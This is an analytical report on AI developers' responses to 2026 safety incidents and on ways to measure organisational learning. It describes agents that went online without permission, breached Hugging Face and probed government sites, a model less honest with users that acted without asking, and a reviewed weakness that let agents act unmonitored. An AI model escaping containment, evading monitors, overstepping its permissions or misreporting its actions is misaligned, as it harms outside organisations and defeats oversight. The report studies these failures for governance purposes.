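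OpenAI therefore now does more than its framework requires, which is the reverse of decoupling. This is better than a strict framework that nobody follows, but OpenAI could drop a safeguard described only in a blog post without revising the framework. A comparison of framework versions like Zhu's would not show the loss, and California's fines for developers that violate their own frameworks might not apply.

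### A second escape, and a model withheld

On 20 September another OpenAI model got online during training, this time through a configuration error. It had limited access and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI's new monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

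Detection had clearly improved since July, but containment had failed again. In August OpenAI had announced stricter barriers between its research systems and the internet, but had only started to put them in place.

During its 11-day pause in training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used data compression tool, and OpenAI fixed them before it resumed training on 1 October. It announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That wording does not rule out a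 route that is harder to exploit.

The day before, METR and Redwood had published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They had found several weaknesses earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but the reviewers had not verified this.

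While training was paused, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, whose predecessor was less than a month old. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the new model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done, and sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission. The *Wall Street Journal* reported her remarks, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business.

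OpenAI withheld the model at a time when Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's best model was clearly ahead. In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players who were behind tended to take more risks, so OpenAI's choice went against that tendency. But a model that deceives its users is also a poor product, and OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base, so it did not lose all the work.

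On 18 November OpenAI set out how it now manages risk from training to release. It trains frontier models without live internet access and requires safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and before public release. It has also introduced safety cases and a central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese technology report by IT之家.

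The new arrangements are vaguer about who can veto a decision. OpenAI writes that its safety decisions "may be reviewed" with its internal advisory group and overseen by the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which has had the power to halt a release since 2025. OpenAI's August statement about the pause does not mention the committee, so the public cannot yet tell from the incidents whether it uses that power.

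### Anthropic, Meta and Google

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), Anthropic had set up the tests incorrectly, and the cases dated back to April. If so, the public learned of the earliest breach at least 91 days after it happened.

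The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* notes that Anthropic reported these findings after OpenAI's disclosure. This suggests one company can learn from another's accident, a possibility the race models leave out. It also means that for months, Anthropic's usual checks had either missed the breaches or not led to their disclosure.

Anthropic halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside partners and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reported that by the end of November the company had also moved staff to safety and security work and said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is evidence of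 effort, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the issues were serious.

Meta disclosed an incident in early August. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* groups it with Anthropic's cases, in which models accessed real organisations during evaluations. Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all reported their incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Other companies besides OpenAI have therefore also discovered incidents late.

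Google is harder to place in this comparison. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, and Google is planning a joint standards body with OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither step shows how quickly Google finds and reports incidents involving its own models. A company that reports few incidents may have safer models or may look less carefully, so ranking companies by how few incidents they disclose would favour those that don't look carefully.

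### Counting the days

The Hugging Face break-in began on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on day five, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. OpenAI's security system raised an alert eight days after the break-in began. OpenAI connected the alert to Hugging Face on day nine and admitted its involvement on day ten.

Another case concerns a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. The event happened on 18 June, and OpenAI gave notice of it 84 days later, on 10 September. By 25 September, OpenAI had publicly disclosed that its agents had probed US government sites, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026). The table counts days from the event and assumes that the portal was among those sites.

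| Case | Event | Discovery by OpenAI | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 18 June | No known date | 84 | About 99 |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 8 (alert), 9 (link to Hugging Face) | 9 or 10 | 5 by Hugging Face, 10 by OpenAI |
| Internet access during training | 20 September | Same day, within 15 minutes | No known date | About 5 |

The time to public disclosure fell from about 99 days to 10 and then to 5 across the three cases in the table, but the cases are too different to establish a trend of improvement. Breaking into a company, probing a government portal and sending a question to a public chatbot leave different traces, and OpenAI has to tell different people about each. The September disclosure may have been quick partly because the case was simple.

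The time to disclosure also depends on the starting date used. OpenAI took 56 days to disclose the Hugging Face case, rather than 10, if the case began on 26 May, when agents first got online without permission. In all three cases, the dates of the events and of their discovery come from the company's own account.

Responses to recent incidents can also look faster than they were, because slow cases from the autumn may still be missing from the table. If an incident had happened on 20 September and OpenAI had taken 84 days to give notice, as it did in the Medicare case, those affected would not have heard until 13 December. At the start of December, the table could include that incident only if OpenAI had given notice sooner.

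OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If it published when each event happened, when it was discovered and when the organisation was told, outsiders could compare similar cases and largely determine whether delays shortened. They would still have to allow for recent cases that nobody has found.

### Replaying July

OpenAI also tested its new monitoring system on recorded activity from July. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. With that much warning, staff could probably have prevented the breach.

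This is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching that kind of behaviour, so good results were to be expected. The September escape was a fairer test because it was new, and the system passed, but a single success does not show how often it would miss something. METR and Redwood also found a way for agents to avoid monitoring, which is a reason for caution.

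An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. In May, people at OpenAI noticed the warning signs, but the tests went ahead. The company now tells its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. This addresses the failure in May more directly than a faster alarm would, because nobody has to prove there is a danger any more before the teams pause.

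### What the pauses cost

| Company | What it stopped or withheld | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Astra work below the new security standard | From 7 August until each part met the standard |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks, disclosed on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training environments | Training environments for several weeks |
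| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days from 20 September |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled |
| Anthropic | First stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

The direct cost of investigating the break-in was small relative to OpenAI's funding. Experts estimated that the company spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing for the investigation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its 2025 funding round alone was worth up to $40 billion.

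Monitoring costs more because it is ongoing. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used for the model activity being monitored. If that activity accounted for half of the company's computing use, monitoring would add about 10 per cent to the total.

Lost time may be the most important effect of these delays. OpenAI interrupted training twice in August and September, for a total of 25 days. Amodei says leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If the gap is three months, 25 days is more than a quarter of it, and Anthropic's six-week delay is almost half. OpenAI kept some research and all its products going during its interruptions.

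Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9 per cent on the day it announced its delay. But the price reflected everything investors learned that day, including Amodei's proposals for laws that would also slow his rivals.

Both companies stopped work although no firm rule forced them to. Anthropic had dropped its unilateral pause commitment nine months before its delay. OpenAI described its August pause as acting on a commitment to slow or stop whenever it finds an unacceptable risk, but OpenAI itself decides when a risk is unacceptable. These cases are evidence against the view that companies pause only when a strict promise binds them, though they are weaker evidence about pauses of a year or more.

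### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In an essay on 12 September, Amodei called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies and governments on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators regardless of what other companies did. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk and Hassabis also backed the essay.

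Embedded evaluators have access similar to that of employees, so they can see internal models, data and discussions that a company would not normally show outsiders. Because they have no stake in the next release, they might connect what separate teams know, which could solve part of the problem behind the missed warnings in May. Their usefulness, like that of other outside evaluators, depends largely on whether they can publish unwelcome findings without losing access.

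Companies have made some progress on external review. Anthropic already works with evaluators who have internal access, and it invited METR to examine its data and interview its staff. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. The estimate was useful to outsiders but awkward for Anthropic, which was calling for a slowdown. A pilot review at OpenAI by METR and Redwood found weaknesses, though it had begun before the September pledge.

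Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, went further and proposed a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the shortest period he proposed. A short trial can reveal practical problems, but it burdens Anthropic much less than the proposed law would.

Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic to delay its next model. If so, the company acted before an accident, which is a better sign of learning than acting after one. He also promised to extend the delay if safety and security had not improved enough by January, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Anthropic has not said publicly how much improvement would be enough, so outsiders will find it hard to judge its decision on whether to extend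 the delay.

Altman and Brockman answered within hours with their own proposal for common safety standards. They want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model crosses an agreed level of ability. They suggest measuring ability by perplexity, which is a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but the companies have not yet agreed on a measure. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki concedes that laboratories cannot easily compare their scores, and outsiders cannot check the figures OpenAI has published.

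### The White House accord and the politics of slowing down

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

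The promise of a board committee added little for OpenAI, which already had one. An external auditor could add more if it can publish its findings. InfoCom reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company breaking a voluntary commitment could endanger the public. He wants Congress to set minimum rules and let states adopt stricter ones.

In September someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. The bill would have overridden some state laws, and it left out the ideas about pacing. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that those ideas were too new to put into legal language and promised to revise the section on state law. Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the proposed federal standard was too weak to justify overriding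 the states. Amodei's position in November was closer to the critics', so outside criticism may have had some effect.

Other critics think the companies are asking for too little. Representative Ro Khanna called for a ban on AI that improves itself and for criminal penalties, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a ban on superintelligent AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Casar answered the November essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better". Critics on the other side suspect that new rules would protect established companies from competition.

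### Learning, or being found out

OpenAI's record on disclosure supports the view that companies acted only after exposure. The public knew about the attack on Hugging Face before OpenAI acted. OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of software packages, only after others had reported it, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. In September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and that company officials knew but had chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI answered that this was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

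On 16 September OpenAI published six more cases and a new process for reporting them. It had discovered one of the six on 9 August, another on 9 July and at least two on 25 May, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. These cases therefore became public between 38 and 114 days after discovery. Under the new process, OpenAI will publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within twelve if they need a minor investigation. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* explains that more complex cases can take longer, especially those involving other organisations. The break-in at Hugging Face would have been one of these complex cases, so the new deadlines are loosest for incidents that harm outsiders.

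The threat of regulation is a weaker explanation. Members of Congress demanded action, but Trump dismissed warnings about existential risk and opposed strict rules. OpenAI and Anthropic also asked for common standards themselves. They may be trying to shape laws they expect anyway, but the request also fits their claim that a careful company falls behind unless its rivals have to be careful too.

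The argument that companies learned from the incidents depends more on their safeguards than on their disclosures. After finding that it had monitored too little, OpenAI extended monitoring to the kind of work where the July agents had escaped, and it detected the next escape within minutes. It also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal tests, although no known leak or accident forced the decision, which suggests that it cared about more than public exposure.

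Altman criticised companies in September for saying that "we will only be responsible if other companies are responsible", but OpenAI's framework still contains a competitor clause. OpenAI says it paused without knowing whether other laboratories had similar standards, so in practice it did not wait for them. If the rewritten framework keeps the clause, OpenAI will be free to act differently next time.

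## Can adaptability be measured? Scorecards, audits and survey scales

An accident can show whether a company is able to correct itself, but legislators, investors and job applicants would rather know beforehand. Several groups already rate AI developers on safety, and researchers in other industries have spent decades studying how organisations handle bad news. Most of the AI ratings describe a company's current practices, so a company that never questions its good practices could score higher than one that has just found and abandoned a bad one.

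### The AI Safety Index

The best-known rating comes from the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six domains:

- **Risk assessment** covers tests for dangerous capabilities, including tests by outsiders before release.
- **Current harms** covers results on safety benchmarks, watermarking and user privacy.
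- **Safety frameworks** covers how the company identifies, analyses and reduces severe risks, and who is responsible for this.
- **Existential safety** covers research and plans for controlling very capable systems.
- **Governance and accountability** covers the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- **Information sharing** covers what the company publishes, how it reports incidents and what it tells lawmakers.

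The institute gathers evidence from public sources and sends each company a questionnaire. Outside experts, seven in the latest edition, then give each company a letter grade in every domain. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute publishes only the average of their grades.

In the first edition, in late 2024, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got a D+ or lower, according to IEEE Spectrum, as quoted in a forum post titled *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The table shows scores from the three editions since then, with an A worth 4 points and an F worth 0.

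| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
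| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 (F) |

### Changed conduct or changed method

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C in July 2026, but its score fell by only 0.03, just enough to cross the boundary between the two grades. If the score is a plain average of seven experts' marks in six domains, one expert lowering one mark from B to C would reduce it by 0.024. A drop as small as OpenAI's therefore shows nothing about its conduct.

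The panel and the indicators also changed between editions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) lists eight experts. Two of them did not take part in the next edition, and one new expert joined. The institute added two indicators, both on current harms. To separate the effect of these changes from changes in conduct, the same experts would have to mark the old evidence against the new indicators.

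Some of the movement in the ranking may come from the questionnaire, because Meta and xAI both seem to have changed whether they answered it. Meta did not answer in 2025, but NDTV does not list it among the four companies that failed to answer in 2026, and it rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI answered in 2025 but seems not to have in 2026, and it fell from fourth to seventh. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) counted answering the questionnaire as one of its 35 indicators and used the answers as evidence for others. But Meta had also published a more detailed safety framework by 2026, so at least part of its rise reflects something it did outside the survey.

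DeepSeek's score more than halved between the two editions, although the company did not respond to the institute for either one. In both editions, the institute mainly criticised DeepSeek for having no published framework and no whistleblowing policy. The fall may therefore owe more to a stricter panel than to worse conduct by the company.

The top scores hardly moved during a period of large changes. Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitment between the evidence cutoffs for the two editions, 8 November 2025 and 3 June 2026. The experts wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided such pledges, and that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios reported this finding under the headline *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-.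 The experts may have thought that its new reports and promised outside reviews outweighed the lost pledge, but readers cannot check this because the institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential.

Mistral, which came last in the index, also criticised it, telling AFP that the method does not suit how it develops models, which it releases for others to download and modify. The institute's own views also affect the scores. One indicator in the December edition was whether a company's leaders had endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute had organised. This measures agreement with a campaign more than safety practice.

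The July edition was still the newest at the start of December 2026. Its evidence ends five weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, so no edition had yet covered how the companies responded to that year's worst incidents.

### Whether companies take advice

The institute also publishes advice to each company, limited to improvements that would take "relatively modest effort". Comparing this advice across editions is a better way to judge adaptability than comparing grades, because it shows what a company did after the institute pointed out a weakness.

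All eight companies in both editions received at least one piece of advice twice. In both December and July, the experts asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to make the danger thresholds in their frameworks measurable. They also twice told Meta to protect whistleblowers better, and twice told Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to publish a safety framework. In December they asked Google DeepMind to clarify how its internal governance bodies relate to one another. In July they praised the company for extending its framework to manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models, but they still could not tell which of those bodies could halt a release.

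A company that can learn may still receive the same advice repeatedly, because seven months is a short time to act or because it considered the advice and disagreed. Anthropic, for example, moved away from fixed thresholds after finding that dangerous abilities were hard to measure. To distinguish refusal from neglect, the institute could ask each company to accept or reject every recommendation and give a reason, then check in the next edition whether it acted on those it accepted. The US National Transportation Safety Board similarly records whether the recipient of each of its accident recommendations has responded acceptably.

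### Checking promises made to governments

A narrower kind of study checks whether companies have kept their own promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the US government from 2023 onwards. These included testing models before release, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights from theft. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

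The researchers gave credit only for public information, so a zero may mean that a company protects its weights badly or that it has published nothing about how it protects them. The Foundation Model Transparency Index found that most developers it scored could describe this protection in general terms. A company that publishes nothing therefore deserves a low mark for openness, but this is not evidence that its model is easy to steal.

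Studies that score companies on whether they keep their promises treat those promises as fixed, so they are good at detecting neglect but poor at distinguishing it from learning. A company that stopped an ineffective test because it had found a better one could lose as many marks as a company that stopped because testing was expensive. A company can also protect its score by promising only what it already does.

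### A rubric with one indicator about revision

The researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI who wrote one of the first grading schemes for safety frameworks did ask about change. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, propose seven criteria, each with a grade from A to F:

| Question | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? | Credibility, robustness |
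| Will the company follow it? | Feasibility, compliance, empowerment |
| Can outsiders confirm this? | Transparency, external scrutiny |

The criteria are divided into 21 more specific indicators. One of the four indicators for robustness is whether the company continually reviews its framework and updates it "where appropriate". Alaga and colleagues want updates to draw on new science and on experience with the framework. Ideally, the framework would also state the conditions under which it is valid and when the company must revise it before continuing to develop or release models.

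A grader who applied this indicator to xAI would find that the company updates its framework often but does not explain the changes. The grader would have to judge from the text whether the changes were appropriate, and the removal of the numerical limit on dishonesty would count heavily against the company.

Anthropic would do better than xAI because it revises its policy often and usually explains why. It has cited experience, such as its finding that staff could not measure a safety margin. But it also dropped its promise to define the tests for each new safety level in advance, and the rubric rewards fixed points for revision such as that promise. A reasonable grader might give Anthropic a B on this indicator and xAI a D, but another might disagree because the rubric has no numerical rule.

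Readers would probably never see those two marks. Alaga and colleagues recommend grading the seven criteria rather than all 21 indicators, which would often take too long. The grade for robustness would then combine the mark for revisions with marks for safety margins, backup measures and stress tests. Two other indicators that help to distinguish learning from drift are whether the company gives reasons, which counts towards transparency, and whether independent experts review the framework, which counts towards external scrutiny. A grader interested in adaptability should report these three indicators together.

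Alaga and colleagues also advise against a single overall grade. Suppose a framework earned an A for its content, an A for the company's likely compliance, and an F for verifiability because no outsider could confirm either. With 4 points for each A and none for the F, the average would be 2.67, a C+ in the AI Safety Index. Multiplying the three grades, which they suggest might work better, would give zero.

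The paper describes three ways to apply the rubric. The first is a survey, preferably of more than 20 experts. The second is a Delphi study, in which experts read each other's anonymous reasons, discuss them and then revise their grades. This exposes weak arguments, but participants may follow the most eminent person in the group. The third is an audit, in which the graders see confidential documents and interview staff. Only auditors could judge most of the questions about compliance, such as whether the people who carry out the framework have any incentive to follow it.

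### What auditors could see

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until 2024, and more than 40 co-authors set out what such audits should include (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*). They argue that publishing more information is not enough, because many details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want independent auditors to examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

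Auditors would get access to model internals, training processes, staff, and records of governance and of how the company divides its computing power. This would settle some disputes that outsiders cannot. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to the problem its Superalignment team worked on, and the computing records would show how much of that the team received. Governance records would show who recommended delaying a release and who overruled them. Interviews could reveal near misses, which a company has little reason to publicise. An auditor who spoke to OpenAI's staff in June 2026 might have heard that agents had already got online without permission in May.

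Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. The second, their near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access to confidential information and covers more of the organisation. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. The third and fourth are not yet feasible.

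They also want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them stop being true. Auditors would study slow-changing matters such as governance and safety culture at intervals, and return after a major release or a serious incident. A return visit is the best chance to observe adaptability. For example, if METR and Redwood Research went back to check OpenAI's repairs to its internal systems, they would learn more about the company's ability to correct itself than they did by finding the weaknesses.

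A standard audit would mostly describe present practice, because it compares what a company does with a fixed list of requirements. To measure learning, auditors would also have to trace changes back to their causes. They could pick 20 changes at random from the past year and check when the evidence for each one reached the decision-makers. Suppose the evidence arrived before the decision in 14 cases, but the company had recorded in only three cases what would make it reverse the change. The company would look responsive but poorly prepared to notice its mistakes. A year later, the auditors could check whether any of those three conditions had occurred and how the company had responded.

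The main objection to audits is that companies usually choose and pay their auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose financial ties and observe waiting periods before moving between auditing and industry, and that a separate body supervise them. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems, so they may benefit if demand for audits grows.

Audits can also become an empty routine. Kroll and colleagues count model-focused audits among "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look beyond the model partly because they share this worry. Kroll and colleagues would look for habits that are harder to fake, such as critical self-examination after a near miss and rewards for employees who constantly find fault.

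### Asking the staff

Hospitals, airlines and factories measure some of these habits with questionnaires. Some measure psychological safety, the shared belief that people can admit a mistake or ask an awkward question without suffering for it. Amy Edmondson of Harvard published the standard scale in 1999. Team members rate how far they agree with seven statements, such as that members of the team can bring up problems and tough issues. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) cites her finding that among 51 manufacturing teams, those with more psychological safety also did more to learn.

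Safety climate questionnaires ask how much priority an organisation really gives to safety when it conflicts with speed or cost. In the 1980s Robert Helmreich and colleagues found that airline pilots' attitudes to communication and teamwork helped distinguish pilots whom examiners rated above average from those rated below average. Other researchers later adapted aviation questions for hospitals, asking staff, for example, whether they would feel safe as patients in their own unit. In 2006 David Hofmann and Barbara Mark found that hospital units with a better safety climate had fewer medication errors and fewer back injuries among nurses.

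Surveys of organisational resilience come closest, in name, to measuring adaptability. *AI Exposure and AI Resilience* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) cites the management scholar Stephanie Duchek, who describes resilience as a capability that links anticipating trouble, coping with it and adapting afterwards. Typical questions are whether staff watch for early warnings and whether the organisation can quickly move people to a new problem. When Amy Lee, John Vargo and Erica Seville tested such a survey on 68 organisations in Auckland, the answers fell into two groups, one about planning and the other about the capacity to adapt.

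Most resilience scales measure whether an organisation survives, which is a serious flaw when assessing AI safety organisations. Mandl and colleagues propose a score for how well software companies can adjust their products and business models to AI, but they have yet to validate it. A safety organisation that kept growing by giving up its mission might score well. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by defining resilience as absorbing disruption while preserving core purposes, but they do not offer a tested scale. The AI Safety Index could borrow Mandl and colleagues' idea of publishing a separate measure of confidence next to each rating, based on the quality of the evidence and how far the assessors agree.

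To validate a survey scale, researchers first check that people answer related questions in similar ways and that members of the same team broadly agree. Agreement matters because a team split evenly between 1 and 5 has the same average score as a team where everyone chose 3, but it has no shared climate to measure. Finally, researchers test whether the scores predict something staff did not report themselves, such as injuries in the following year.

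The last step often gives results that are hard to interpret. A 2010 meta-analysis by Jeremy Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than safety climate predicted injuries. A poor score may therefore partly reflect a recent accident. Objective counts can mislead too. When Edmondson compared hospital units in the 1990s, the better-led units had higher recorded rates of drug errors, probably because their nurses were less afraid to report them. Similarly, an AI company that discloses more incidents may just be more willing to report them.

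No published work appears to have used any of these scales inside an AI laboratory. Outsiders learn what staff think mainly from resignations, leaks and open letters, which come from people who chose to speak. A survey of all employees would reduce this bias. OpenAI could have run one before and after it merged safety with research in July 2026, to see whether staff found it harder to object to a release afterwards.

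Employees with valuable shares may be reluctant to give survey answers that could embarrass the company, and members of a small safety team may fear that managers will recognise them. An outside body would have to collect the answers and publish results only for large groups. Since researchers cannot validate a scale against catastrophes that have not happened, they could test whether it predicts smaller events, such as how long a company takes to stop an activity after the first warning.

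### The instruments compared

The table compares these instruments with those from earlier sections. Outsiders can apply most of them without a company's help, but the best evidence for telling learning from drift is in the company's own records.

| Instrument | What it observes | Who supplies the data | How a company could game it | Can it tell learning from drift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Present practice and disclosure | Public sources and companies' answers | Fairly easily, by answering the survey and publishing more policies | Not from the grades, but repeated advice offers a clue |
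| Studies of voluntary commitments | Public evidence that a company kept its promises | Public sources | Easily, by promising only what it already does | No |
| Stelling and colleagues' scores | The text of a safety framework | The company's published framework | Easily, with firmer wording | No, though rescoring shows the direction of a change |
| Silent revision rate | Whether a company announces its changes | Old and new versions, and changelogs | Only by announcing more, which would help readers | No, because it leaves out the reasons |
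| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Disclosure | Companies or the researchers' own searches | Fairly easily, by disclosing harmless facts | No |
| Alaga rubric | The quality of a framework and the chance that the company follows it | Public sources, or company records in an audit | Fairly easily from public documents, less so in an audit | Partly, if graders report revisions, reasons and expert review separately |
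| Frontier AI audit | Decisions and practices inside the company | Company records, systems and staff | With difficulty, if auditors are independent and have deep access | Yes, if auditors trace changes to their causes and return later |
| Staff surveys | Whether people feel able to raise problems | Employees | Easily if managers can see individual answers | No, but they show whether the conditions for learning exist |
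| Response times to incidents | How fast a company detects, stops and discloses a problem | Mostly the company | Fairly easily, by choosing a later starting date | Partly, if the incidents are similar |
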